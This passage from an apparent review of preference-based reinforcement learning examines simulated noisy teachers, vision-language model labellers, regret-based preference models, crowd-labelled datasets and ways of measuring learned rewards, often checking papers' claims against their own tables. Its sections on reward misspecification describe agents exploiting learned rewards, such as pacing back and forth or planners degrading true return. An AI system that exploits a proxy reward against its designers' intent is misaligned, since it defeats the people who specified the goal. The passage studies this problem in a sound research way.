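The main method tested was RIME, which was designed for noisy answers. It compares each answer with the reward model's prediction, keeps answers that roughly agree, and reverses those that disagree strongly. This works for uniform noise because correct answers outnumber wrong ones for every kind of pair, so the reward model learns the right pattern and its predictions disagree with the errors. The filter can fail if the errors cluster. If 20% of all answers are wrong and they all fall on the most similar fifth of the pairs, every answer about those pairs is wrong. A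 reward model that fits these answers will agree with them, so the filter will keep them.

Li, Kethireddy and Das also ran three methods without a noise filter: PEBBLE; SURF, which adds the reward model's own predictions to the training labels; and RUNE, which encourages the agent to explore where the reward is uncertain. Each result is the average of five runs. The next table counts outcomes based on the final scores in three simulated walking and running tasks. Excluding uniform noise, each task has 28 settings, from seven patterns of noise at four rates.

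| Task | RIME did worse than with the same rate of uniform noise | At least one of the other three methods beat RIME | PEBBLE beat RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 26 | 24 | 18 |
| Quadruped | 21 | 8 | 4 |

Feature-dependent errors harmed RIME more than uniform ones in 58 of 84 settings, though not in most of the Walker settings. Li, Kethireddy and Das claim in their abstract that a method with no filter can outperform RIME in the majority of settings. At least one of the three methods without a filter did so in 45 of the 84, but that count compares RIME with the best of the three in each setting. PEBBLE alone beat RIME in 30, mostly on HalfCheetah. RIME also loses more often in their text than in their tables. On Quadruped, for example, they write that it lost in 56% of cases, but the final scores give 28% with uniform noise included.

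The most extreme result was on HalfCheetah with 40% of answers wrong, where RIME scored 309 with uniform noise, 270 with distance noise and 0.04 with the hybrid of distance and margin. PEBBLE, which has no filter, scored 280 with that hybrid, so it was still possible to learn from a teacher with this pattern of errors.

The type of noise can also change how the methods rank. On the robot-arm task Hammer, with 10% uniform noise, RIME ranked first of the four with 4,058, and PEBBLE ranked second with 2,478. With 10% distance noise, RUNE ranked first with 2,468, and RIME ranked last with 1,378. RIME's drop is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though its last place is less certain.

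Many of the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. On Walker, the standard deviation between runs was often about 170, so with five runs per setting, a difference of 100 is roughly one standard error. For the hybrid of magnitude and margin, Li, Kethireddy and Das tried several mixtures and report the one they found optimal for each task and noise rate. "Optimal" apparently means most damaging, which makes this noise look worse than a fixed mixture would.

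Some patterns of wrong answers did less harm than uniform noise. On Walker, RIME performed better with distance noise than with uniform noise at three of the four rates. The paper's explanation is that similar segments earn similar rewards, so a wrong answer about them does little harm. On the button-pressing task with 40% of answers wrong, RIME scored 2,907 with magnitude noise and 1,238 with uniform noise. Another pattern, designed to get past RIME's filter, reverses answers where the wrong answer best fits the reward model's prediction. On Walker, even this did less harm than uniform noise at all four rates. Perhaps a wrong answer that is close to the reward model's prediction doesn't change the model much.

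The printed formula for the magnitude noise can't by itself produce error rates of 10 to 40%, so anyone who wants to reuse this noise should look at the code. The formula gives an error probability of $(1+|\Delta|)/(2+|\Delta|)$ when the first segment has the larger feature by $|\Delta|$, and one minus this when the second does, so the error rate averages 50% over the two orders of the segments.

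Errors are easier to handle when the experimenter knows their pattern. On Walker with distance noise, Li, Kethireddy and Das dropped the answers about the most similar pairs, in proportion to the known noise rate, and this consistently improved RIME. They acknowledge that knowing the pattern is a strict assumption, and a real project would rarely know it in advance.

### Vision-language models as teachers

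A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, can compare two pictures of a robot without access to the ground-truth reward. It could therefore replace people in a real project as well as in a testbed. In a testbed, the experimenter can use the ground-truth reward to count the model's mistakes.

Li, Kethireddy and Das used three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. For each query, the model first described two still images and compared them against the goal. It then chose one or answered that it was unsure, and the program left unsure answers out of training. The table also shows agents trained with the same share of wrong answers spread at random. Higher returns are better.

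| Task | Model size | Wrong answers | Return with the model's answers | Return with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer (robot arm) | 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer (robot arm) | 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer (robot arm) | 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

In the first row, the smallest model was wrong almost half the time on CartPole, yet the agent still learned to balance the pole. Random errors at the same rate made the agent fail completely. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of similar images, so its answers on pairs that clearly differed were good enough to learn from. On Soccer, no teacher was good enough for the agent to solve the task. The goal sometimes hid most of the ball, and in one example the model described the ball as out of view when it was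 in the net.

The larger models have only one run each, so the order of the other rows means little. These models are also well behind the best available in 2026, and a stronger one might do much better on Soccer. The useful finding for testbeds is where the errors fall, which suggests that a uniform error rate simulates a vision-language teacher poorly and that the error rate alone is a poor predictor of whether the agent will learn.

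Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *SPEAR* that vision-language teachers often decline to answer when a comparison is visually difficult, and that each query takes a lot of computation. SimTeacher has no setting for this kind of refusal, since its Skip teacher discards pairs with low reward, whether or not the difference is easy to see. SPEAR's method asks only about pairs that the model can probably tell apart, and uses guidance generated by the model to help the agent explore at first. It reached an average success rate of 88.9% on robot-arm benchmarks, 23.3 points above the comparison methods, and learned three tasks on a real robot.

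*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses Google's Gemini as the teacher on four Meta-World tasks and a real robot arm. It treats Gemini's answers as noisy and randomly switches off parts of the policy network during training so that the policy doesn't overfit to individual mistakes.

Some disagreements with the hidden reward may not be mistakes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that when two images are compared, a robot arm may have better control of an object in one, while the object is closer to its destination in the other. Which image is better depends on whether control or distance matters more, and a scripted teacher decides this by a rule that someone chose.

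### Do people add up rewards?

All the scripted comparisons so far, even the noisy ones, assume that the better segment is the one with more total reward. This is the partial return model of preference. If people judge behaviour in some other way, adding errors to the comparisons won't make the simulation realistic.

An agent in a corridor might receive a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a return of −2, so under the partial return model a teacher is equally likely to choose either, although nearly everyone would prefer the first.

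Knox and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), propose that people compare regret, meaning how much worse the agent acted than it could have. Regret depends on the optimal advantage of each action,

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best expected return from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best expected return after taking action $a$ first. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The regret of a segment is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, and the preference formula keeps its form, with advantages in place of rewards:

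$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t A^*(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t A^*(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t A^*(s^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

In the corridor, a step away from the goal has a reward of −1 and makes the remaining journey one step longer, whereas a step towards the goal makes it one step shorter. The step away therefore has an advantage of −2. Two such steps have a total regret of 4, and two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, so a regret teacher prefers the clip that moves towards the goal with probability $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98%.

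Knox and colleagues found that regret described real people's choices better than partial return, and that reward functions learned with regret performed better. They left tests with deep neural networks to later work. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the two models make the same predictions if both segments start in the same state and end in terminal states, and each action has a fixed outcome. The objection is therefore most serious for short clips from the middle of an episode, which most testbeds use.

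*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* also examines what happens when people choose by regret but the reward model assumes partial return. The two formulas differ only in what they add up, so the reward model learns the advantage and treats it as a reward. With a perfect fit this would do no harm, because the best actions have an advantage of zero and all others have a negative advantage. But comparisons don't determine the constant part of the reward. In the corridor, if the model's output is 1.5 too high at every step, a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step back earns −0.5. Pacing back and forth then earns 1 per round trip, so an agent can earn more by pacing than by reaching the goal and ending the episode.

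B-Pref probably suffers less from this problem than the corridor example suggests, because its tasks have dense rewards. These give the agent credit for partial progress, so the reward within a segment already reflects some of what a person would look for. If the reward came only at the end, most pairs of segments would have equal returns, and a partial return teacher could only choose between them at random.

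Researchers also still use partial return because it is simple. A method based on regret has to estimate the best possible future behaviour each time its reward model changes, unless it learns the policy directly from the preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives this simplicity and the amount of research already built on partial return as reasons to keep using it. A simulated regret teacher is easier to build than a regret-based learning method because the experimenter knows the true reward. In a small grid, they can calculate $A^*$ exactly, and in a larger task they could estimate it from a well-trained expert agent.

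The regret model assumes that the person imagines an agent that acts perfectly from now on. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people may instead imagine what this particular agent would do. For example, if a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it, the cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. The paper's formula replaces $A^*$ with the advantage under the policy that the person expects the agent to have after training.

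One experiment tested the consequences in a small grid with cliffs. The agent took a random action a fixed share of the time. A program simulating the teacher computed preferences from an assumed share, which could differ from the true one. The table shows the trained agents' average returns.

| Agent's share of random actions | Teacher assumes there are none | Teacher assumes the true share |
|---|---|---|
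| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief about how often the agent moved at random raised the return by at most about one point for the agents that made more random moves. When 10% of moves were random, it lowered the return. Underestimating a good agent did much more harm. When the agent made no random moves but the teacher assumed that 30% were random, the return fell from 7.92 to 1.71. In this grid, a teacher that assumes perfect behaviour therefore does little damage, which gives some support to using the simpler regret model.

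Dandekar and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of simulated driving clips, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who saw the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than those who saw good driving ($p=0.015$). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that a random person from the crash group would lean more towards the cautious clips than a random person from the good-driving group about 66% of the time, counting ties as half.

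This is fairly weak evidence that what people have seen an agent do can change their answers. Neither group differed significantly from the people who watched nothing, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Watching a crash may also make people favour caution in general, whatever they believe about this car. Still, none of SimTeacher's settings could produce the effect, because none represents what the teacher has seen the agent do before.

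### Why use unrealistic errors?

Lee and colleagues concede that none of their simulated teachers may model a real person exactly. They change one setting at a time to isolate its effect. An experimenter can't make people err exactly 10% of the time in one experiment and 20% in the next while keeping everything else about them the same. This is easy with a program, so any difference in the results must come from the error rate or from chance.

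*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses the same approach to study its own teacher, replacing the vision-language model with a program of fixed accuracy on a door-opening task. The program preferred the image in which the door was closer to its target position or, if the door positions matched, the one with the gripper nearer the handle. It then reversed a set share of its answers. Agents generally learned faster as the accuracy rose, and an accuracy below 50% produced feedback that pushed them away from the goal. Comparing different vision-language models would have shown this less clearly, because they differ in where they make mistakes as well as how often.

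This is a good defence of experiments about causes, and even the case against uniform noise depends on it. We know that the pattern of errors mattered on HalfCheetah only because Li, Kethireddy and Das held the error rate at 40% and changed only the pattern. But such an experiment doesn't show which pattern people produce. Anyone who claims that a method tolerates 20% errors should therefore state the pattern as well as the rate, and the claim is safer if it holds for several patterns. To find out how the method would do with people, an experimenter could collect a few hundred human answers about clips with a known reward and check whether the disagreements fall mainly on similar pairs, on hidden details or on segments that differ in regret. The experimenter could then build a simulated teacher that errs in the same cases.

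## What changes when people give the feedback?

A scripted teacher computes its answers from the ground-truth reward, so it needs no instructions. With people, the experimenter has to explain the task, choose how to show the clips and decide which answers to discard, and each of these can change the labels.

### A crowd of 100 workers

Yuan and colleagues paid about 100 people to label data for Uni-RLHF. The workers were 18 to 45 years old, came from many professions and had no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. They compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each of 29 datasets, and another 4,000 pairs for the walking robot's attributes. The clips lasted four seconds for walking robots and two seconds for Atari games.

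Yuan and colleagues gave each worker a description of the task, rules for choosing, and five pairs that they had labelled themselves, with an explanation of each choice. For Atari, they also told workers to play the game for at least ten minutes. They mixed in some pairs that experts had labelled, and discarded labels that fell below a set accuracy. They also checked answers during collection and revised the task descriptions to deal with common problems.

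They tested these steps on a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. Experts labelled 300 clips. Crowd workers then labelled clips in five runs of 100 clips each, in three settings: with the task description alone, with the five examples added, and with the filter added as well. Agreement with the experts rose at each step and reached 98%.

The examples probably helped people understand the task, but part of the last gain came from removing workers who agreed less often with the experts. Suppose eight workers agree with the experts 98% of the time and two agree 60% of the time, for an average of about 90%. Dropping the two raises the average to 98%, even though no worker has improved. The driving rules are also unusually precise. For example, workers must prefer a car that reaches the finish line over one that doesn't, and may call a tie if the average speeds differ by less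 than 0.2 metres per second. Workers who labelled the walking robots had to judge whether a gait looked normal, so their agreement with experts could easily be lower.

### Crowd labels against scripted labels

Yuan and colleagues then trained agents on crowd labels, on scripted labels and on the true reward. They used implicit Q-learning (IQL) for the robot and driving tasks and a version of conservative Q-learning for Atari. The table gives averages over three seeds. On the robot tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

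| Task | Crowd labels | Scripted labels | Ground-truth run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots in the MuJoCo simulator (nine datasets) | 73.3 | 73.7 | 81.6 |
| Ant mazes (six datasets) | 55.9 | 58.9 | 57.2 |
| Robot hand (nine datasets) | 49.3 | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| Atari: Breakout | 33.5 | 3.0 | 79.9 |
| Atari: Qbert | 11,302 | 8,171 | 11,013 |
| Atari: Boxing | 64.5 | 62.4 | 78.2 |
| Atari: Enduro | 191.5 | 189.5 | 196.9 |
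| Atari: Pong | 18.6 | 18.5 | 14.5 |
| Driving: success rate over three scenarios | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that crowd labels are competitive with scripted ones in most environments. The averages support this, but three seeds are few, and a single dataset or run can strongly affect an average. On the walking robots, scripted labels did better on seven of the nine datasets. The crowd average is almost as high mainly because of Hopper-Medium-Replay, where crowd labels led to a score of 87.1 and scripted labels to 70.1, a gap only about twice its standard error.

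The same problem appears in the other direction on the robot hand tasks. Nearly all of the crowd labels' deficit comes from one dataset of expert hammering, where crowd labels scored 91.2 with a standard deviation of 62.3, and scripted labels scored 127.4 with almost no variation. Two runs near 127 and one near 19 would produce that average and spread. If that is what happened, one failed run accounts for nearly all of the difference between crowd and scripted labels on the robot hand tasks.

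The result also depends on the policy learner. With TD3+BC, an offline learner that combines reinforcement learning with imitation, crowd labels led to an average score of 51.9 on the walking robots, compared with 74.8 for scripted labels, although a different reward model design reverses the order. With IQL, crowd labels can fairly be called "competitive", but the experiments do not support that claim in general.

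Learners can also score well on some of these datasets with almost no reward information, as the trivial-reward test showed for other learners. On HalfCheetah-Medium, IQL scored 43.3 with crowd labels, while conservative Q-learning scored 43.2 with zero rewards in the experiments of Li and colleagues. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports zero-reward scores for IQL on four of the walking-robot datasets. Walker2d-Medium-Expert is nearly useless as a test, since IQL scored 100.7 with zero rewards and 109.9 with the true reward. But on Hopper-Medium-Replay it scored only 28.0 with zero rewards, so much of its 87.1 with crowd labels must come from the labels. The comparison is rough because the two works used different code.

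### When the score measures something else

The workers who labelled walking robots were told that the goal was to travel far and use little energy, but that they should prefer a robot that walks normally to one that slips or hops on one leg, even if the second travels further. The simulator's reward has no term for a normal gait, so an agent that learned this preference perfectly could score lower, which may explain part of the gap between 73.3 and 81.6. However, the gap is almost the same with scripted labels, which come from the reward itself, so much of it probably comes from learning a reward from a limited number of comparisons.

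In the Atari games, the instructions match the score much more closely. For Breakout, Enduro and Qbert, workers were in effect told to prefer the clip that scored more. Agents trained on crowd feedback have a large lead over those trained by the scripted teacher in Breakout, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the lead is small and well within the variation between runs. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details of play that a simple sum of rewards leaves out. This is plausible, because many two-second clips of Breakout probably contain the same number of hits, so the scripted teacher rates them equally, while a person can see that the paddle is about to miss the ball. Even so, the crowd-trained agent earned less than half as much as the ground-truth run.

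For driving, the ground-truth run is an imperfect reference because its reward doesn't match the reported score. The designed reward has eight terms, including penalties for changing lanes and for taking time, but the table reports how often the car reached its goal. The workers' first rule was to prefer the car that reached the end, which is closer to the reported score. Crowd labels beat the designed reward only on the left turn (0.70 against 0.53). They did worse on the straight road (0.62 against 0.71) and when other cars cut in (0.80 against 0.85). The crowd-trained driver was slower on average only on the straight road, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as more conservative.

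When the simulator cannot measure the goal, experimenters can also ask people to judge the trained agent. Yuan and colleagues did this for "humanness", one of the five qualities in their attribute labels. They set the walking robot's target for humanness to 0.1, 0.6 and 1, and showed the three resulting clips to five people without telling them the settings. All five picked the clip set to 1 as the most human-like, and four picked the clip set to 0.1 as the least. If all five had been guessing, the chance that they would all pick the right clip as the most human-like was 1 in 243, so the agent evidently responded to the setting. However, the test could not rank competing methods, because it used only three clips, all from one method.

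### Two other comparisons of human and scripted labels

*Preference Transformer* (2023), which introduced a transformer-based reward model, had already compared scripted labels with small batches of expert labels. According to Yuan and colleagues, the two often disagreed, which suggested that scripted labels could be misleading. Frequent disagreement doesn't show how much harm scripted labels do, though, since wrong answers about similar clips sometimes did little harm in the experiments with simulated errors.

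The 2026 work on video-based optimal transport tested this more directly by training agents on both kinds of label. Its method, VOTP, normally starts from ten labelled pairs. A pretrained video model converts each clip into a list of numbers, and VOTP matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones that look similar, then copies the preferences to thousands of new pairs. The human labels for the walking robots came from *Preference Transformer*, and four people with no background in robotics labelled the robot-arm tasks. The next table also includes IQL's scores with zero rewards and with the true reward. All scores are averages over five seeds, and the robot-arm scores are success rates in per cent.

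| Dataset | Zero rewards | Scripted labels | Human labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Medium-Expert | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 | 104.5 |
| Walker2d-Medium-Replay | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 | 72.6 |
| Walker2d-Medium-Expert | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 | 109.9 |
| Door-open | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 79.2 |
| Drawer-open | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 83.2 |
| Plate-slide | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Sweep-into | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 65.6 |

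The averages for scripted labels match the paper's main results, but some of the published standard deviations look like copying errors. With scripted labels, plate-slide and sweep-into have the same standard deviation (5.4), although the main results list 7.4 for sweep-into. The two tasks also have the same standard deviation with human labels (11.3). The small differences on these tasks should therefore be treated with caution.

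On the four robot-arm tasks, human and scripted labels led to almost the same success rates. Human labels scored lower overall, 75.5 against 78.6, entirely because of the two Walker2d datasets. On Walker2d-Medium-Expert, the agent with human labels did worse than the agent with no reward information. The people may have preferred a style of walking that earns less reward, or the labelled pairs may have been a poor sample, since one unusual answer can have a large effect when a method copies a few answers to thousands of pairs.

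Human labels did better on Hopper-Medium-Replay. The comparison excluded this dataset because even large numbers of scripted labels did not work there with any method tried. With human labels, VOTP scored 91.1, slightly above the 87.5 that IQL reached with the true reward. Crowd labels also had an advantage on this dataset in Uni-RLHF.

A possible reason is that people can see what is about to happen. Suppose one hopper lunges forward at 3 metres per second and is about to fall when the clip ends, while another hops steadily at 2. If each step earns the hopper's speed plus 1 point for staying upright, ignoring the small torque penalty, the first earns 800 over 200 steps and the second 600, so a scripted teacher prefers the lunge. Under Uni-RLHF's instructions, workers should prefer the steady hopper. A dataset drawn from many stages of training probably contains many such near-falls, but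 neither work tested this explanation.

### How the question and the screen change the answers

In the hopper example, too, people don't seem to add up the reward in a clip. Researchers usually respond by changing the preference model to fit people better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* instead tries to change how people answer, so that their answers fit whichever model the algorithm assumes.

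The experiments used a small game in which a delivery vehicle crosses a grid. Each move subtracts 1 or 2 points, a coin adds 1, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Participants first learned these values by playing, then compared pairs of paths, most of them three moves long. Because everyone had learned the same reward, the experimenters could calculate each path's partial return and regret and test which of the two measures better predicted people's answers.

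The experiments tested three kinds of intervention. In the first, the screen showed the partial return or the regret of each path, which is impossible in a real project because the reward is unknown. In the second, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised on pairs of paths with feedback. In the third, only the question changed. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

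| Intervention | Intended model | People (intervention / control) | Did answers move towards the model? | Learned reward compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values on the screen | partial return | 39 / 42 | yes | better |
| Values on the screen | regret | 43 / 42 | yes | better |
| Training | partial return | 10 / 10 | yes | worse |
| Training | regret | 10 / 10 | yes | better |
| Training, then a different game | partial return | 10 / 10 | yes | better |
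| Training, then a different game | regret | 10 / 10 | no | better |
| New question | partial return | 9 / 9 | yes, slightly | better |
| New question | regret | 9 / 9 | not significantly | better |

To judge a learned reward, the experimenters split the answers into batches, learned a reward from each batch and counted how often the resulting agent was near-optimal, meaning that it closed more than 90% of the gap between random and optimal play. They compared these counts by looking at the curves, without a statistical test, so the last column is less certain than the one before it.

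Training people to follow the partial return model made their answers fit that model better but made the learned reward worse. The paper attributes the worse reward to the model's problem with the constant part of the reward. Its conclusion states that all the training improved the learned rewards, which contradicts its results. Better agreement between people and an assumed model is therefore not enough if the model cannot recover the reward from the pairs people see.

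When people judged a different game from the one they had trained on, regret training had no clear effect on their answers. Participants in that group said they found it harder to concentrate and follow the method, and the experimenters suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired them. Their answers also could improve less, because untrained people's answers already matched regret more closely than the answers of people trained on partial return matched partial return.

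A further experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit. It also tested a third model, change in expected return, which counts the points earned on a path and the prospects at its end. Unlike regret, this model includes good or bad luck in the tunnels. The question written for it, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved answers significantly towards regret but not towards change in expected return. Experimenters therefore need to test whether a question has its intended effect.

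These groups are small, and uneven exclusions make them harder to compare. In the training experiment, the experimenters removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial return group and 1 of 11 from the regret group for failing a comprehension test or a check on their answers. The regret training may have taught people the game better, in addition to teaching them the preference model. The experimenters argue from their full results that better knowledge of the reward does not explain the effects, but the uneven exclusions are a reason to repeat the experiment with more people.

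Uni-RLHF's instructions probably influenced its workers in similar ways. Workers had to judge which clip was more helpful for achieving the agent's goal, which encourages people to think about what happens after the clip ends. But the rules for comparing two normal walkers refer only to the distance covered in the clip. The reward model treats both kinds of answer as comparisons of total reward. Another laboratory that asked a different question about the same clips might get different labels from equally careful people.

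### Frozen labels or a live study

An experimenter who wants human feedback can recruit people to answer new queries or reuse a fixed set of labels at no cost, as VOTP did with the three-year-old labels from *Preference Transformer*.

A frozen set contains answers only to the queries people were asked when it was collected. With 1,000 clips there are 499,500 possible pairs, and 2,000 labels cover 0.4% of them, so a new rule for selecting queries would nearly always choose an unlabelled pair. Yuan and colleagues collected new answers to compare query samplers, although they already had 2,000 labels for the same dataset. Restricting the rule to labelled pairs would leave it a small pool to choose from, as in Shin and colleagues' maze experiment. Online learning also needs answers about new behaviour, which a frozen set doesn't contain.

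A live study avoids these limits but costs more. The training experiment paid each person $7.50. If the 19 excluded people were paid too, its 1,500 usable answers cost about 25 cents each. Christiano and colleagues' estimate of $36 for 5,000 labels is less than one cent each. Much of the difference comes from teaching and testing people before they give usable answers. A live study comparing four methods, with five runs each and 500 queries per run, would need 10,000 answers and cost about $2,500 at 25 cents per answer. Each additional method would add about $625.

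Live results also depend on who takes part. In the experiment on question wording, the experimenters excluded 33 of 60 people. They stopped at nine per group because one group still lacked a tenth person who had passed the test, and the pool of available participants might have changed if they had kept recruiting. A laboratory that recruits from another website, or from the same one a year later, may get different answers. It should therefore run an older method alongside the new one, assigning people to the two at random, instead of comparing its results with published scores.

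For most development work, frozen labels seem the better choice, provided that the method doesn't choose its own queries. A live study makes more sense for a few finished methods, especially if their main claim is that they ask better questions. In both cases, a later researcher needs more than the final labels to repeat the work:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact question, instructions and examples, with the date of any change | Wording can change answers, and early and late labels may follow different instructions |
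| The videos as people saw them, including speed, camera angle and left-right order | People judge the picture, which the recorded states do not fully determine |
| Every answer with a time and an anonymous worker number, including ties, "can't tell" and rejected answers | Others can then try a different filter or study disagreement between workers |
| The expert-labelled pairs and the accuracy threshold | A figure such as 98% agreement depends on both |
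| Recruitment, pay, training and the number of people excluded from each group | Exclusions can make groups differ before the comparison begins |
| For a live study, the agent's saved state and random seed at each query | Later clips depend on earlier answers, so the same queries cannot otherwise be recreated |

Such records are easy to lose. In the experiment that showed values on the screen, a data-management error destroyed the excluded participants' answers, and the experimenters no longer know how many people they removed. Uni-RLHF's documentation gives the full instructions, the number of pairs, the clip length and the frame rate. But its list of labelled datasets omits the expert recordings of the robot hand, although its results include crowd scores for them. A researcher who wanted to repeat the hammering result would first have to find out which labels produced it.

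## How can a testbed tell a reward model's failure from a policy learner's?

An agent's final score depends on both how well the reward model captures the task and how well the policy learner maximises the reward it receives. A low score can therefore come from a wrong reward or from an agent that never learned to pursue a right one. High scores are ambiguous too, because a cautious offline learner can do well with a meaningless reward if the recorded behaviour it learns from is good. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives another example, in which a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks them A, C, B. The agent behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A. If the environment changes and A is out of reach, it goes to C, the worst outcome.

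In a testbed, the experimenter has the ground-truth reward and can use it to measure the reward model directly or to replace one part of the system while keeping the rest.

### Measuring the reward model without training an agent

The easiest measure to compute is accuracy on held-out preferences, the share of answers kept out of training that the reward model predicts correctly. It needs neither an agent nor the true reward, so a real project can use it too. It shows whether the model has overfitted its training answers. However, the held-out pairs contain the same kind of behaviour as the training pairs, while an agent that maximises the reward will produce other kinds.

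Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how much this matters for a robot that plans its actions with a learned reward. At each step, the planner simulates 256 action sequences of 20 steps, all noisy versions of what a policy copied from the labelled data would do. The reward model scores the sequences, and the planner executes the first action of a weighted average that favours high scores. Lower temperature settings favour them more strongly, which makes the search harder. The reward model's held-out accuracy stayed between 75% and 97%, yet harder search cut the true return by up to 76%. For a drawer-opening task, one of the two researchers labelled 300 pairs of clips and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they decided. The copied policy opened the drawer in all ten runs, but at every temperature of 0.1 or below, the planner opened it in none of 20.

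A reward model's low accuracy can also mislead. In the same work, the Uni-RLHF crowd labels agree with the true ranking on only 73% of HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of Hopper pairs, so even the true reward would have low accuracy on them.

Another measure is the Pearson correlation between learned and true reward over all the steps in a dataset. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) reports it alongside the agents' returns. The paper's method, SARA, rewards behaviour for resembling the preferred segments as a group. The table compares SARA with Preference Transformer, which fits the Bradley-Terry model to each pair. Both used human labels and the same policy learner, IQL, with eight seeds.

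| Dataset | Preference Transformer: correlation | Preference Transformer: return | SARA: correlation | SARA: return | Ground-truth run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Medium-Replay | 0.04 | 74.5 | 0.39 | 84.7 | 92.3 |
| Hopper-Medium-Expert | −0.09 | 89.6 | 0.55 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| Walker2d-Medium-Replay | 0.34 | 74.4 | 0.73 | 78.2 | 77.5 |
| Walker2d-Medium-Expert | 0.50 | 109.7 | 0.84 | 108.4 | 107.6 |
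| Kitchen-Partial | 0.22 | 59.5 | 0.39 | 64.8 | 44.9 |
| Kitchen-Mixed | 0.01 | 53.3 | 0.06 | 50.5 | 54.0 |

SARA's reward correlates better with the true reward on all six datasets but leads to a higher return on only three. On Hopper-Medium-Expert, Preference Transformer's reward has almost no correlation with the true reward, yet agents trained on it had a higher average return than those trained on the true reward. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that a reward learned from expert-heavy data can be better for training than the environment's own reward. They may be right, but the lead is only nine points and the standard deviations on this dataset range from 28 to 48, so it could easily be chance.

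Part of the problem is that correlation penalises differences that don't affect the best policy. The main example is reward shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where the potential $\Phi$ assigns each state an arbitrary number. Along a trajectory, each state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so the terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$ at the start and a last term that discounting shrinks towards zero. The agent can't change where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

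In a simple example, an agent moves between a left and a right room and earns 1 for every step that ends in the right room. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.5$, and the potential is 0 in the left room and −4 in the right room.

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after EPIC's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| left to left | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| left to right | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| right to left | 0 | 4 | −0.5 |
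| right to right | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |

The true and shaped rewards have a correlation of −0.24 over these four moves, but they have the same best policy. Under the shaped reward, going right gives a reward of −1 and then 3 at every later step, for a discounted total of 2, while staying left gives 0.

The last column comes from the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which Gleave and colleagues designed to ignore such differences. To compute it, the experimenter first converts each reward function to a standard form:

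$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\bar m.$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average reward for moving from state $x$ to a random next state with a random action, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. If shaping has added $\gamma\Phi(s')$, the term $\gamma\,m(s')$ subtracts it again. The term $-m(s)$ restores the $\Phi(s)$ that shaping took away, and the last term removes the averages left over. The next step is to compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

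$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change a correlation, so scale has no effect either.

Gleave and colleagues tested the distance in a maze where a point must travel around a wall to reach a goal. In the table, AIRL learns a reward from demonstrations while training a policy on it. "Mirage" is a handmade reward designed to mislead agents. It matches the true reward except at a spot behind the wall, where it gives more reward than at the goal. The returns of fresh agents are averages over nine seeds, and higher is better.

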